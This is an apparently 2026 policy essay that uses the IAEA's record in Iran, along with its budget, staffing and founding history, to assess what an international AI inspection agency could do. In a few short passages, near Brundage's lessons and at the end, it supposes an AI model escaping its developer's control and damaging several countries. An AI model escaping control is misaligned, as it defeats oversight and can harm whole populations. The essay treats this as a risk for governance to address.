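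By late November inspectors had not entered any of the enrichment plants bombed in 2025. Grossi told the Board that they had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 30 November ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026) reported that Iran's position had not changed. Iran's president had said in September that the country would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

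### What the IAEA no longer knows

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the first strikes began. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained:

**440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235**

In June 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment, at 25 kg per significant quantity. Inspectors are supposed to check such material every month (Liechtenstein 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*), but by the end of November 2026 they had missed 17 months in a row.

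The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The remainder, up to about 240 kg or nearly six significant quantities, could be elsewhere. Satellite images have shown vehicles around the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

Restoring continuity of knowledge will take more than renewed access to the sites. If inspectors returned and found 400 kg of the 441 kg, the missing 41 kg would contain almost exactly one significant quantity, and Iran could say that it had leaked from broken containers or lay under rubble. Before the strikes, inspectors could have checked seals and camera footage. Now they would have to sample wreckage and estimate how much had escaped, and an error of less than 10 per cent could hide enough material for a bomb.

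Inspectors have also lost track of Iran's centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Inspectors stopped monitoring centrifuge production in 2021, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran might have had available to install there.

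### Did inspection work?

On one reading, inspection worked. The IAEA confirmed for more than two years that Iran was keeping to the 2015 limits, reported each breach after 2019, and could still estimate the uranium stock on the day of the attack. As a rough comparison, governments knew far more about Iran's uranium in the week before the attack than at any time since, so bombing has been a poor substitute for inspection.

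The other reading is that the knowledge gained from inspections prevented neither the build-up nor the war. Iran went from a small stock of reactor-grade uranium to enough near-weapons-grade material for ten bombs while inspectors measured it. Accurate reports may even have made war more likely, because an exact figure for a dangerous stock can alarm a neighbour. The IAEA also did not find Natanz or Fordow by itself.

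The evidence favours the first reading for declared plants and the second for the political outcome. Iran built up its enriched uranium after the limits collapsed, and inspectors had no power to keep the limits in place. Safeguards alone did not stop Iran from accumulating uranium enriched to 60 per cent, whereas the 2015 deal capped its stock while both sides complied. An AI agency that only counted chips and training runs would resemble safeguards without the deal. It could report that a country was nearing a dangerous capability, but it would have no agreed limit to cite.

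### Brundage's lessons

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote his article on Iran in June 2025, during the bombing. He supports an "IAEA for AI" and thinks it would most need access to the largest data centres and credibility as a neutral judge of the facts. Brundage argued that the IAEA largely had the equivalent of both, and that nobody seriously doubted its main conclusions about Iran. War still broke out because Iran and its opponents wanted different things.

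He expects an AI agency to do best where governments' interests overlap. Few governments want AI to escape control or help terrorists make biological weapons, so they might agree on minimum safety and security standards and audit everyone with a great deal of computing power. This could ease some of the pressure on competitors. It would not settle how to deal with a country that rejected the rules or a danger that the rules did not cover.

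Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder to verify. He thinks an AI agency could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models but would struggle with the top 100, let alone the top 1,000. It might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

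Brundage's last lesson is about response time. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to respond if it broke the limits. He thinks the equivalent period for some changes in AI could be hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous projects might take months. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might help inspectors keep up. The auditors would help with detection, but a response that depended on 35 governments would still take weeks.

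His point about credibility has held up less well. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA now calls its reporting "politically influenced" (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*), and Grossi's campaign for UN Secretary-General has not helped the agency's credibility. The ambassador also says that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram" of material. Even if that is true, it does not answer the 2025 finding, which was about uranium that Iran had never declared.

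### Could inspection reports guide an attack?

Iran's most serious argument against readmitting inspectors is that their findings could help an enemy choose targets. In November 2026, Iran told IAEA members that the United States would inevitably learn what the inspectors found because it sits on the Board, and that nothing guaranteed it would not use the information "for further attacks". Iran also mentioned an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Earlier that month, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

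The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Iran is stonewalling. They cite Grossi's repeated statements that no technical reason prevents access and that his inspectors are ready to return. They also say that nothing can suspend a safeguards agreement. Iran argues that treaties make exceptions for obligations that war has made impossible to perform, and says it needs an agreed procedure for inspecting bombed sites. The four governments address safety and legal duty but not the point about targeting.

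There is no public evidence that inspectors supplied targets for the 2025 strikes, and the attackers had little need for their help. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002, and Western intelligence had found Fordow. But Iran's argument is stronger for any future strike. Nobody outside Iran seems to know where all the uranium is, so an inspector's report giving its location would help an attacker target it. The IAEA's reports on Iran are confidential, but they go to all member states, and news agencies often quote them the same day.

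War may make it impossible for Iran to escort inspectors through a collapsed tunnel, but it does not stop Iran from stating how much uranium survived. Still, Iran's argument shows how an attack can give a state a reason to refuse inspection that other governments find hard to dismiss. It is also awkward for the Board that one of the two countries that bombed Iran is among those demanding access.

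### Lists of AI data centres

An AI agency would start with a list of the largest data centres, and governments might worry that a rival could use it to choose targets. For most sites the list would add little, since researchers already publish the locations of the biggest ones.

Inspectors inside a data center would learn more sensitive things, including which halls held the training chips, where the power and cooling were most vulnerable, and how staff guarded the model weights. A spy could use the same information to steal a model. A country with a hidden or underground site would have the most to lose, but an agency would most want that kind of site on its list.

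Inspectors can protect sensitive information partly by collecting less of it. The IAEA's 1972 template lets a state keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, where inspectors can consult it without taking it away. An AI agency could do the same with floor plans and security arrangements, and tell its board only whether a site had passed. Rival governments would then have to trust the inspectors' findings without seeing the evidence, which would be hard for the United States and China to accept.

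Governments could also promise not to attack the data centres on the list. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement covers. A similar pact would give a government a reason to declare a data centre, because an undeclared one would have no protection. The pact would depend on governments keeping their word, but an attack on an inspected site would at least be a clear breach.

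The founders of an AI agency should also decide in advance how inspections would resume after an attack, since Iran and the IAEA have failed for more than a year to agree on this. Inspectors would need to determine what had survived. Chips would be easier to recount than uranium in a bombed tunnel, but models would be harder to account for, because an operator could copy the weights to another site before the attack.

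## Money and staff

The IAEA would need extra money to return to Iran's bombed sites, and in 2026 it struggled to pay for its existing work. In June Grossi told the Board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

### What inspections cost

The IAEA's regular budget, which all members must help pay, is €442.1 million for 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). Verification, which is almost entirely safeguards work, takes 39 per cent of the operating part of the budget, or €171.4 million. The agency also lists work that it can do only if members or other donors give more money.

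| 2026 plans | Regular budget | Extra money needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, including equipment and buildings | €172.4m | €51.3m | €223.7m |
| Nuclear security (protection against theft and terrorism) | €7.3m | €43.0m | €50.3m |
| Everything else except technical cooperation projects | €262.4m | €93.3m | €355.7m |

Technical cooperation projects add €129.1 million, which brings the total to about €759 million.

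The IAEA has roughly 2,500 staff. In September 2026 John Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two Directors General, wrote in APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* that the agency has about 800 inspectors. That figure probably includes analysts and technicians, and it is likely that a few hundred people regularly visit plants.

Spread over the 1,300 or so places that inspectors covered in 2024, the 2026 operating budget for verification works out as:

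**€171.4 million ÷ 1,300 ≈ €132,000 per location**

The figure rises to about €172,000 if all the extra money arrives. It includes laboratories, satellite images and analysis in Vienna as well as the visits. The cost varies widely between countries. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, calculated that safeguards in Iran cost about €12.1 million a year more than Iran contributed.

### How members pay

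The IAEA bases each member's share of its regular budget on the UN's scale, which mainly reflects national income. The United States pays the most, 25 per cent compared with 22 per cent at the UN. Most other members pay slightly less than their UN share. For 2026 the agency multiplied those shares by about 0.962, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025).

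After the NPT came into force, developing countries complained that they were paying to inspect a nuclear industry that mostly belonged to rich countries. In 1971 the Board gave them a discount, known as shielding, on the safeguards part of their bills, and the richest members make up the difference. The agency is phasing the discount out, and only the poorest of the four shielded groups still has one. It now pays 88 per cent of the normal rate. China used to save the most, nearly €1.8 million in 2015 by Findlay's figures, but its group lost the discount in 2024.

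The IAEA's technical cooperation relies on voluntary payments, and the agency sets a target for each member. Since 1997 it has considered how much of that target a member has paid when allocating money for projects (VCDNP, *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, 2023). A separate voluntary fund, set up in 2002, pays for most nuclear security work.

### Decades without growth

In the 1980s the main Western contributors, who consult each other in the Geneva Group, began to insist on "zero real growth" across the UN system, meaning that budgets could rise with inflation but no faster. According to APLN, this later became the stricter "zero nominal growth", under which budgets do not rise at all and inflation reduces their real value every year.

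Members froze the 2026–27 budget, refusing the Secretariat's request for 3.8 per cent more each year to cover rising prices. This cost the agency €51 million over the two years. G-77 (2026), speaking for developing countries and China, objected that the second year's freeze amounted to another cut of 3.8 per cent.

The regular budget was €321 million in 2012, according to the news agency IPS. It has since risen by 38 per cent, but euro-area prices have risen by roughly a third, so the budget has grown little in real terms. The agency's workload has grown faster. Inspectors carried out just over 2,100 inspections in 2010 and more than 3,000 verification activities in 2024, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same activities. The EU expects safeguards to need more money as the amount of nuclear material under inspection increases.

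Some governments think the limits on the agency's budget have been good for it. Findlay cites UN auditors who found that zero real growth had pushed it to become more efficient. He accepts this but calls the policy a blunt instrument whose damage shows only over many years. The agency's laboratories outside Vienna became so run-down that they broke its own safety recommendations, until members paid for repairs. The IAEA also could not afford wide-area environmental sampling. This is a serious gap because its inspectors missed Natanz and Fordow, and sampling might detect such secret plants from traces in the surrounding air, soil or water.

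### Late payment

Members often pay late, and the problem has become much worse. In May 2026 they still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 bill and enough to pay for more than eight months of safeguards. The EU called the increase unprecedented. By June more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not paid for 2026.

The United States and China are together responsible for 45 per cent of the budget, and Carlson and Tilemann write that both have increasingly failed to pay on time. The American delays began in 1981, when Congress made a one-time saving by moving the payment from 1 January, when dues are payable, to the next American fiscal year, which starts in October. To reverse this, Congress would have to pay two years' dues in one year.

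More recent delays may have more to do with policy. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) describes limits on American funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, almost certainly including the IAEA. Carlson and Tilemann call the American and Chinese delays "bullying behaviour" that could influence the IAEA's priorities.

The IAEA has little protection against a large contributor withholding its dues. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so it can hold back a full year's dues without penalty. In 2016 the agency's reserve covered about two weeks of regular spending.

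An AI agency that used a similar scale would depend on the same two countries. This would be a bigger problem for it than for the IAEA, which inspects little in either. The AI agency would mainly inspect those countries' developers, and either government could respond to an unwelcome report by paying late.

### What donors get for their gifts

Voluntary money fills some of the gaps, but donors often specify how the agency must spend it. Findlay argues that these earmarked gifts move the agency away from the priorities its members agreed on. Western governments give generously for nuclear security and safeguards, while many developing countries would prefer more technical cooperation. Gifts also vary from year to year, which makes planning difficult, and the Secretariat has to spend time raising and managing them.

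The United States has gained the most influence of this kind. In 2013 it gave €22.2 million for safeguards on top of its compulsory €35.7 million, together about a third of all safeguards funding. Private donors can set conditions too. NTI offered money for a reactor fuel bank if others matched it, and the IAEA now has one, built entirely with donations.

Members have known about the problem since at least 2008, when Mohamed ElBaradei complained that 90 per cent of the nuclear security programme depended on voluntary funding, which always came with conditions (UN News, *Short of funds and resources, UN nuclear agency at crossroads, warns chief*, 2008). The figure is still 85 per cent in the plans for 2026.

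Findlay's evidence is about which work the agency does. He does not show that a donor has ever changed an inspector's conclusion about a country. But an accused state can easily claim that one has, and American funding makes it easier for Iran to portray the agency as a Western tool.

### Hiring inspectors, and refusing them

The IAEA's Statute requires it to put competence and integrity first when it hires, then to consider how much members contribute and recruit from as many countries as possible. It also requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Most professional staff start on three-year contracts and have to leave after about seven years, although the agency makes exceptions, including for some inspectors.

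Rotation brings in people with recent experience and spreads knowledge of safeguards to more countries, but the agency regularly loses people it has trained. According to a 2010 report for the US government, cited by Findlay, rigid rotation and retirement rules made it harder to attract and keep experts. Findlay adds that the agency has since taken steps to fix this. Voluntary funding also makes recruitment harder, because the agency can offer only one-year contracts for jobs funded this way. Findlay writes that many leading experts have refused to leave a secure job and move abroad on those terms.

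A state can also refuse particular inspectors. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Director General proposes an inspector and the state has 30 days to accept or decline. It can withdraw its acceptance later and need not give a reason. The agency then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

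Iran has used its right to reject inspectors several times. In September 2023 it barred several inspectors after Western governments criticised it at the Board. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country, including experts on enrichment. The agency could send replacements, but they did not know Iran's plants as well. Iran's action was legal, so the Board had no clear breach to condemn.

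States' right to refuse inspectors might do more damage to an AI agency than to the IAEA. Most people who have worked on frontier models are American or Chinese, or work for American or Chinese companies. The United States and China would probably reject each other's citizens as likely spies. Inspectors from other countries would then have to do most of the work, and few of them would have trained a frontier model.

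The founders of an AI agency could limit states' right to refuse inspectors without abolishing it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object to inspectors when the OPCW first proposes them, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after receiving notice of the inspection.

### Setting the budget beside AI spending

The IAEA's annual verification budget is about $200 million. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. If they spend all of that, the four companies will together spend as much as the IAEA's verification budget in less than three hours, on average.

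The IAEA also pays much less than leading AI companies. Its 2026 operating budget includes €324.1 million for salaries and benefits, or about €130,000 for each of its 2,500 staff. The true average is somewhat higher, because voluntary funds pay for some of the staff. *The Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Earlier that year, *The New York Times* reported that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. One year of that offer would cover about a sixth of the IAEA's salary bill.

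The IAEA also polices an industry far richer than itself, so these comparisons do not rule out an AI inspectorate. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity that the world's nuclear plants produced in 2014 would have been worth about $120 billion, or 600 times the IAEA's verification budget today. Inspectors need less money than the industry they inspect, because checking a plant is much cheaper than building one. An AI agency would also have far fewer sites to visit. If it had the IAEA's verification budget and inspected only the 100 largest data centres, it could spend $2 million a year on each.

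Pay is a bigger obstacle than the total budget. A nuclear engineer can join the IAEA without losing a huge amount of income, but a leading AI researcher might have to take a pay cut of 90 per cent or more. This matters most for testing models, because those inspectors need skills close to the developers' own. An agency could hire accountants, electrical engineers and data-centre staff, at much lower salaries, to count chips, read power meters and audit records.

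Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they think is important. The British AI Security Institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it pays far less than either. But the institute is a national body in a city where many AI researchers already live. An international agency might ask researchers to move abroad on a short contract, with no certainty that their own government would pay its dues to the agency.

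### Borrowed experts and company fees

The IAEA borrows experts whose governments continue to pay them. An AI agency could do the same, and could also borrow staff from companies. Lent staff would bring skills the agency could not otherwise afford, though only for a few years at a time. Findlay warns that lent experts, like earmarked gifts, can distort an agency's priorities. Staff lent by AI developers would also have a conflict of interest, since they might have to inspect a competitor or a future employer. Barring them from inspecting either would help, but there are so few frontier developers that this might rule out many of the best candidates.

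Fees could ease the shortage of money. The IAEA recovers only about €1.5 million a year under safeguards agreements, less than 1 per cent of what verification costs. Findlay discusses several ways to charge more to those who benefit from nuclear power. He cites a calculation that a charge of 0.015 US cents per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity would have raised $360 million in 2014, well above the present verification budget. He doubts that governments or the industry would accept it, and points out that the amount of nuclear electricity a country produces is a poor measure of how much it gains from the IAEA's work.

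AI companies could pay for inspections more easily. A budget of $200 million would cost the four companies about 27 cents for every $1,000 of their planned capital spending. But with so few companies paying, each would have some of the power over the agency that the United States and China have over the IAEA. A company that paid the agency directly could delay its fee after a critical report, so governments would probably have to collect the money by law.

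## How long the IAEA took to gain its powers

The IAEA carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway, more than eight years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. The Additional Protocol, which strengthened inspectors' right to look beyond declared material, did not come until 1997.

Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked for the agency until 1981, describes these years in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The IAEA published the book, so it is a better source for dates and arguments than for how well the agency performed.

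| Date | Step | Time since Eisenhower's speech of December 1953 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | The Statute comes into force | 3½ years | The speech, and the Soviet decision to join the talks |
| January 1961 | First safeguards rules, for smaller reactors | 7 years | Canadian uranium for a Japanese reactor |
| 1964–68 | Rules for large reactors and fuel plants | 10–14 years | Exports of power reactors, and a change in Soviet policy |
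| July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature | 14½ years | Fear that many more countries would build a bomb |
| 1971 | The Board approves the template for comprehensive agreements | 17 years | Deadlines in the NPT |
| May 1997 | The Board approves the Additional Protocol | 43 years | Iraq's secret programme |

### The founding talks

The United States sent the Soviet Union an outline of the agency in March 1954. Moscow wanted governments to renounce nuclear weapons first, and warned that spreading reactors would spread material for bombs. An American official later recalled telling the Secretary of State that the Soviet foreign minister understood this technical point better than the Secretary did.

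The United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union, and in early 1955 it began drafting the Statute with Britain, France and a few uranium producers, eight countries in all. The Soviet Union agreed to take part that July, though it is unclear whether it feared being left out or was responding to the general thaw after Stalin's death. It joined the drafting group in February 1956 with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India, and the twelve countries produced a nearly final text in eight weeks.

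The eight-country draft already contained the Statute's greatest weakness, which was that joining the agency did not oblige a state to admit inspectors. The twelve countries argued mainly about how closely to inspect the states that accepted the agency's help, and India led the opposition.

India objected that safeguards would burden countries unequally. A country with its own uranium could build reactors without the agency's help and so avoid inspection. A country that needed help would have to accept safeguards on the material it received and on each successive generation of plutonium made from it, so India argued that it would never be free of inspectors. India wanted to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in a reactor called CIRUS, from safeguards, and to postpone the subject until the agency was negotiating with individual governments. France, which resented American efforts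 to keep it from getting the bomb, supported India on uranium.

In September 1956, 82 states met in New York to settle the text of the IAEA's statute, where several developing countries compared safeguards to colonialism. They particularly disliked a clause that let the agency take custody of plutonium a state had extracted but did not need for its reactors. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist, said this would put countries that accepted help at the mercy of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the planned Board of Governors.

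India won modest concessions. The Statute limits the agency's inspection rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise under which the agency must return a state's surplus plutonium if the state requests it for an approved peaceful use. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. Fischer suggests that the Soviet Union did better because the Statute included its proposal that the agency report security questions to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

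The conference approved the Statute on 23 October, after less than five weeks. Its rules helped, since delegations had only eight working days to propose amendments and each amendment needed a two-thirds majority. A slower conference might have ended without a treaty, because six days after the approval Israel invaded Egypt, Britain and France followed, and the Soviet Union soon crushed the uprising in Hungary.

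### What moved each later step

The IAEA spent its first years in deadlock. Its Board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. In 1958 the United States agreed that Euratom, rather than the IAEA, would inspect the nuclear material it sent to six Western European countries. The American member of the Board had warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but the US government cared more about strengthening Western Europe.

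In 1959 Canada and Japan had the agency apply safeguards to three tonnes of Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor, which forced the Board to decide what inspectors would do. The first general rules followed in January 1961, but they covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which excluded most power stations.

The spread of reactors soon made that limit impractical. Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan. In February 1963 the Board agreed, without a dissenting vote, to extend the rules to reactors of any size. India did not object, perhaps because it wanted the reactors. That June the Soviet Union, which had voted with the critics for years, said it had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union changed its position mainly because it feared West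 Germany's growing nuclear industry.

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, made a non-proliferation treaty more urgent, though it came too late to explain the Soviet change of mind. France had already tested a bomb in 1960, and President Kennedy had warned that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s. Ireland had been calling for a treaty since 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union had each written a draft by 1965, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968.

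The NPT set a deadline for safeguards agreements, and a committee open to all IAEA members wrote the template in about eight months. Governments took much longer to apply it. West Germany, Italy and their Euratom partners without nuclear weapons did not bring their agreement into force until February 1977, about seven years after the NPT took effect, and Japan followed that December.

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from CIRUS, a reactor that India had been planning during the IAEA's founding talks and that ran without IAEA safeguards. Every Board member who spoke, except India's, expressed concern, but nobody proposed condemning the test. The IAEA gained little power as a result. Because India had called the explosion peaceful, the Secretariat began asking states outside the NPT to rule out every kind of nuclear explosive, not only weapons. Exporting countries tightened their own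 rules and published them in 1978, but IAEA inspectors got no new right of access.

The largest change since the NPT came nearly six years after the Board found Iraq in non-compliance. In June 1995 the Board approved the reforms that needed no new legal authority. The others needed a new agreement, and some European Union governments worried about trade secrets and objected that the nuclear-weapon states would escape the extra burden. A committee held 55 meetings before the Board approved the agreement, called the Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

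In 1992, weapons designers from four nuclear powers studied the captured Iraqi documents and judged that Iraq had been at least three years away from building a crude bomb. A second country at the same stage in 1991 might therefore have built one before the reform was ready.

### AI and Guterres's one-year deadline

Suppose the computing power of the largest known AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, the pace Epoch AI has measured. Over the time the IAEA took to get from Eisenhower's speech to a treaty in force, the result would be:

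**44 months ÷ 7 months ≈ 6.3 doublings, or nearly 80 times the computing power**

Shortages of power and chips may slow this growth, but even at half the rate the figure would rise about ninefold. Abilities also spread quickly. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the best closed models in cyber skills by six to seven months, which is less time than the IAEA's members needed to write their template.

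António Guterres wants governments to move much faster than they did in the 1950s. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked them to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with credible and independent oversight. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua reported that he told the Security Council the next day that AI was changing economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt. He pointed to two UN bodies that could help, a scientific panel on AI and a forum where every country can discuss how to govern it.

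He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune. The one-year deadline is realistic for these because governments could agree on them without a treaty that national parliaments have to ratify. The IAEA's quickest work was similar. Small groups of experts or diplomats wrote a text in weeks or months once governments had settled its purpose.

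Agreement on inspection would be harder to reach. The founders of the IAEA needed 16 months just to bring the Soviet Union into negotiations, and the United States still rejects global governance of AI. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so pressing states to meet his deadline will fall to his successor.

### Can a weak agency grow stronger?

Supporters of an AI agency reply that it can start small, as the IAEA did, and gain powers later. Their best evidence is a clause that Thailand proposed at the 1956 conference, apparently at American prompting. It let the IAEA apply safeguards to any of a state's nuclear activities if the state asked. Some delegates thought it naive, because no government would invite inspectors in for no reason. The drafting committee did not bother to say how the agency would recover the cost of these safeguards. After 1970 the clause became a legal basis for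 inspecting every NPT party without nuclear weapons.

The IAEA's experience also helped, because it already had inspectors, rules and a record of using them when the superpowers wanted someone to verify the NPT. By then it had outlived its original purpose. Eisenhower had mainly wanted the agency to shrink the American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, but according to Fischer's *Looking back*, by 1957 none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to begin soon. Röhrlich notes that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the IAEA's founders as the future of AI does to governments now. The founders could not have designed the right agency at the start, and those of an AI agency probably can't either.

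The IAEA's powers grew because the Soviet Union came to support them and because countries wanted reactors that only a few suppliers could sell. In the 1960s the United States began to require IAEA inspections in place of its own. Almost every customer objected at first, but they needed American supplies. An AI agency might get similar help from the countries that make advanced chips, as long as buyers cannot get the chips elsewhere.

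The IAEA could also start out weak because nuclear power spread slowly. By mid-1964, the agency's safeguards agreements covered only 36 reactors in 11 countries. An AI agency would start work when huge data centres were already running.

Even so, the delay did harm. Within weeks of the 1956 conference, France decided to supply Israel with the Dimona reactor and the technology for extracting plutonium. France and China tested bombs before the NPT existed, and the treaty then recognised them as nuclear-weapon states. If AI rules arrive just as slowly, the countries and companies that moved fastest may be able to demand similar privileges.

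The record therefore supports founding a weak agency early only if its treaty lets the agency gain more powers later. The Board could adopt the safeguards rules of the 1960s without asking national parliaments, whereas the Additional Protocol needs each state's consent. Founders of an AI agency could copy the Thai clause and let the board write the technical rules, so that a later agreement would have something to build on.

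### Do crises speed up negotiations?

Fischer observed that governments limited the IAEA's role when nuclear energy was doing well and expanded it when things went badly. The clearest example of quick action is the response to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Five months later, IAEA members adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping after them, and the reporting convention was in force by the end of October.

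These duties were easy to accept because a government gave up little by promising to warn its neighbours. Governments did not adopt binding rules on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in the United States, had not even led to a duty to report accidents. The US government doubted that international agreements on nuclear safety were necessary and regarded the subject as mainly a national responsibility.

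Crises have done less to speed up inspections. The Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq about five weeks after the fighting stopped in 1991, but those powers applied only to that defeated country. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped bring about a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year, but the NPT took almost six years. The confrontations over Suez, Hungary and Berlin made agreement harder by turning the IAEA's Board into a place for the superpowers to quarrel.

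An AI disaster would probably have equally mixed effects. If a model escaped its developer's control and damaged several countries at once, governments might quickly agree to report such incidents, much as Guterres has already asked them to do. If one great power used AI to attack another, the two would be more likely to blame each other than to let in inspectors. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first one could be catastrophic. Governments could at least draft agreements beforehand, so they would not spend the months after a disaster arguing over definitions.
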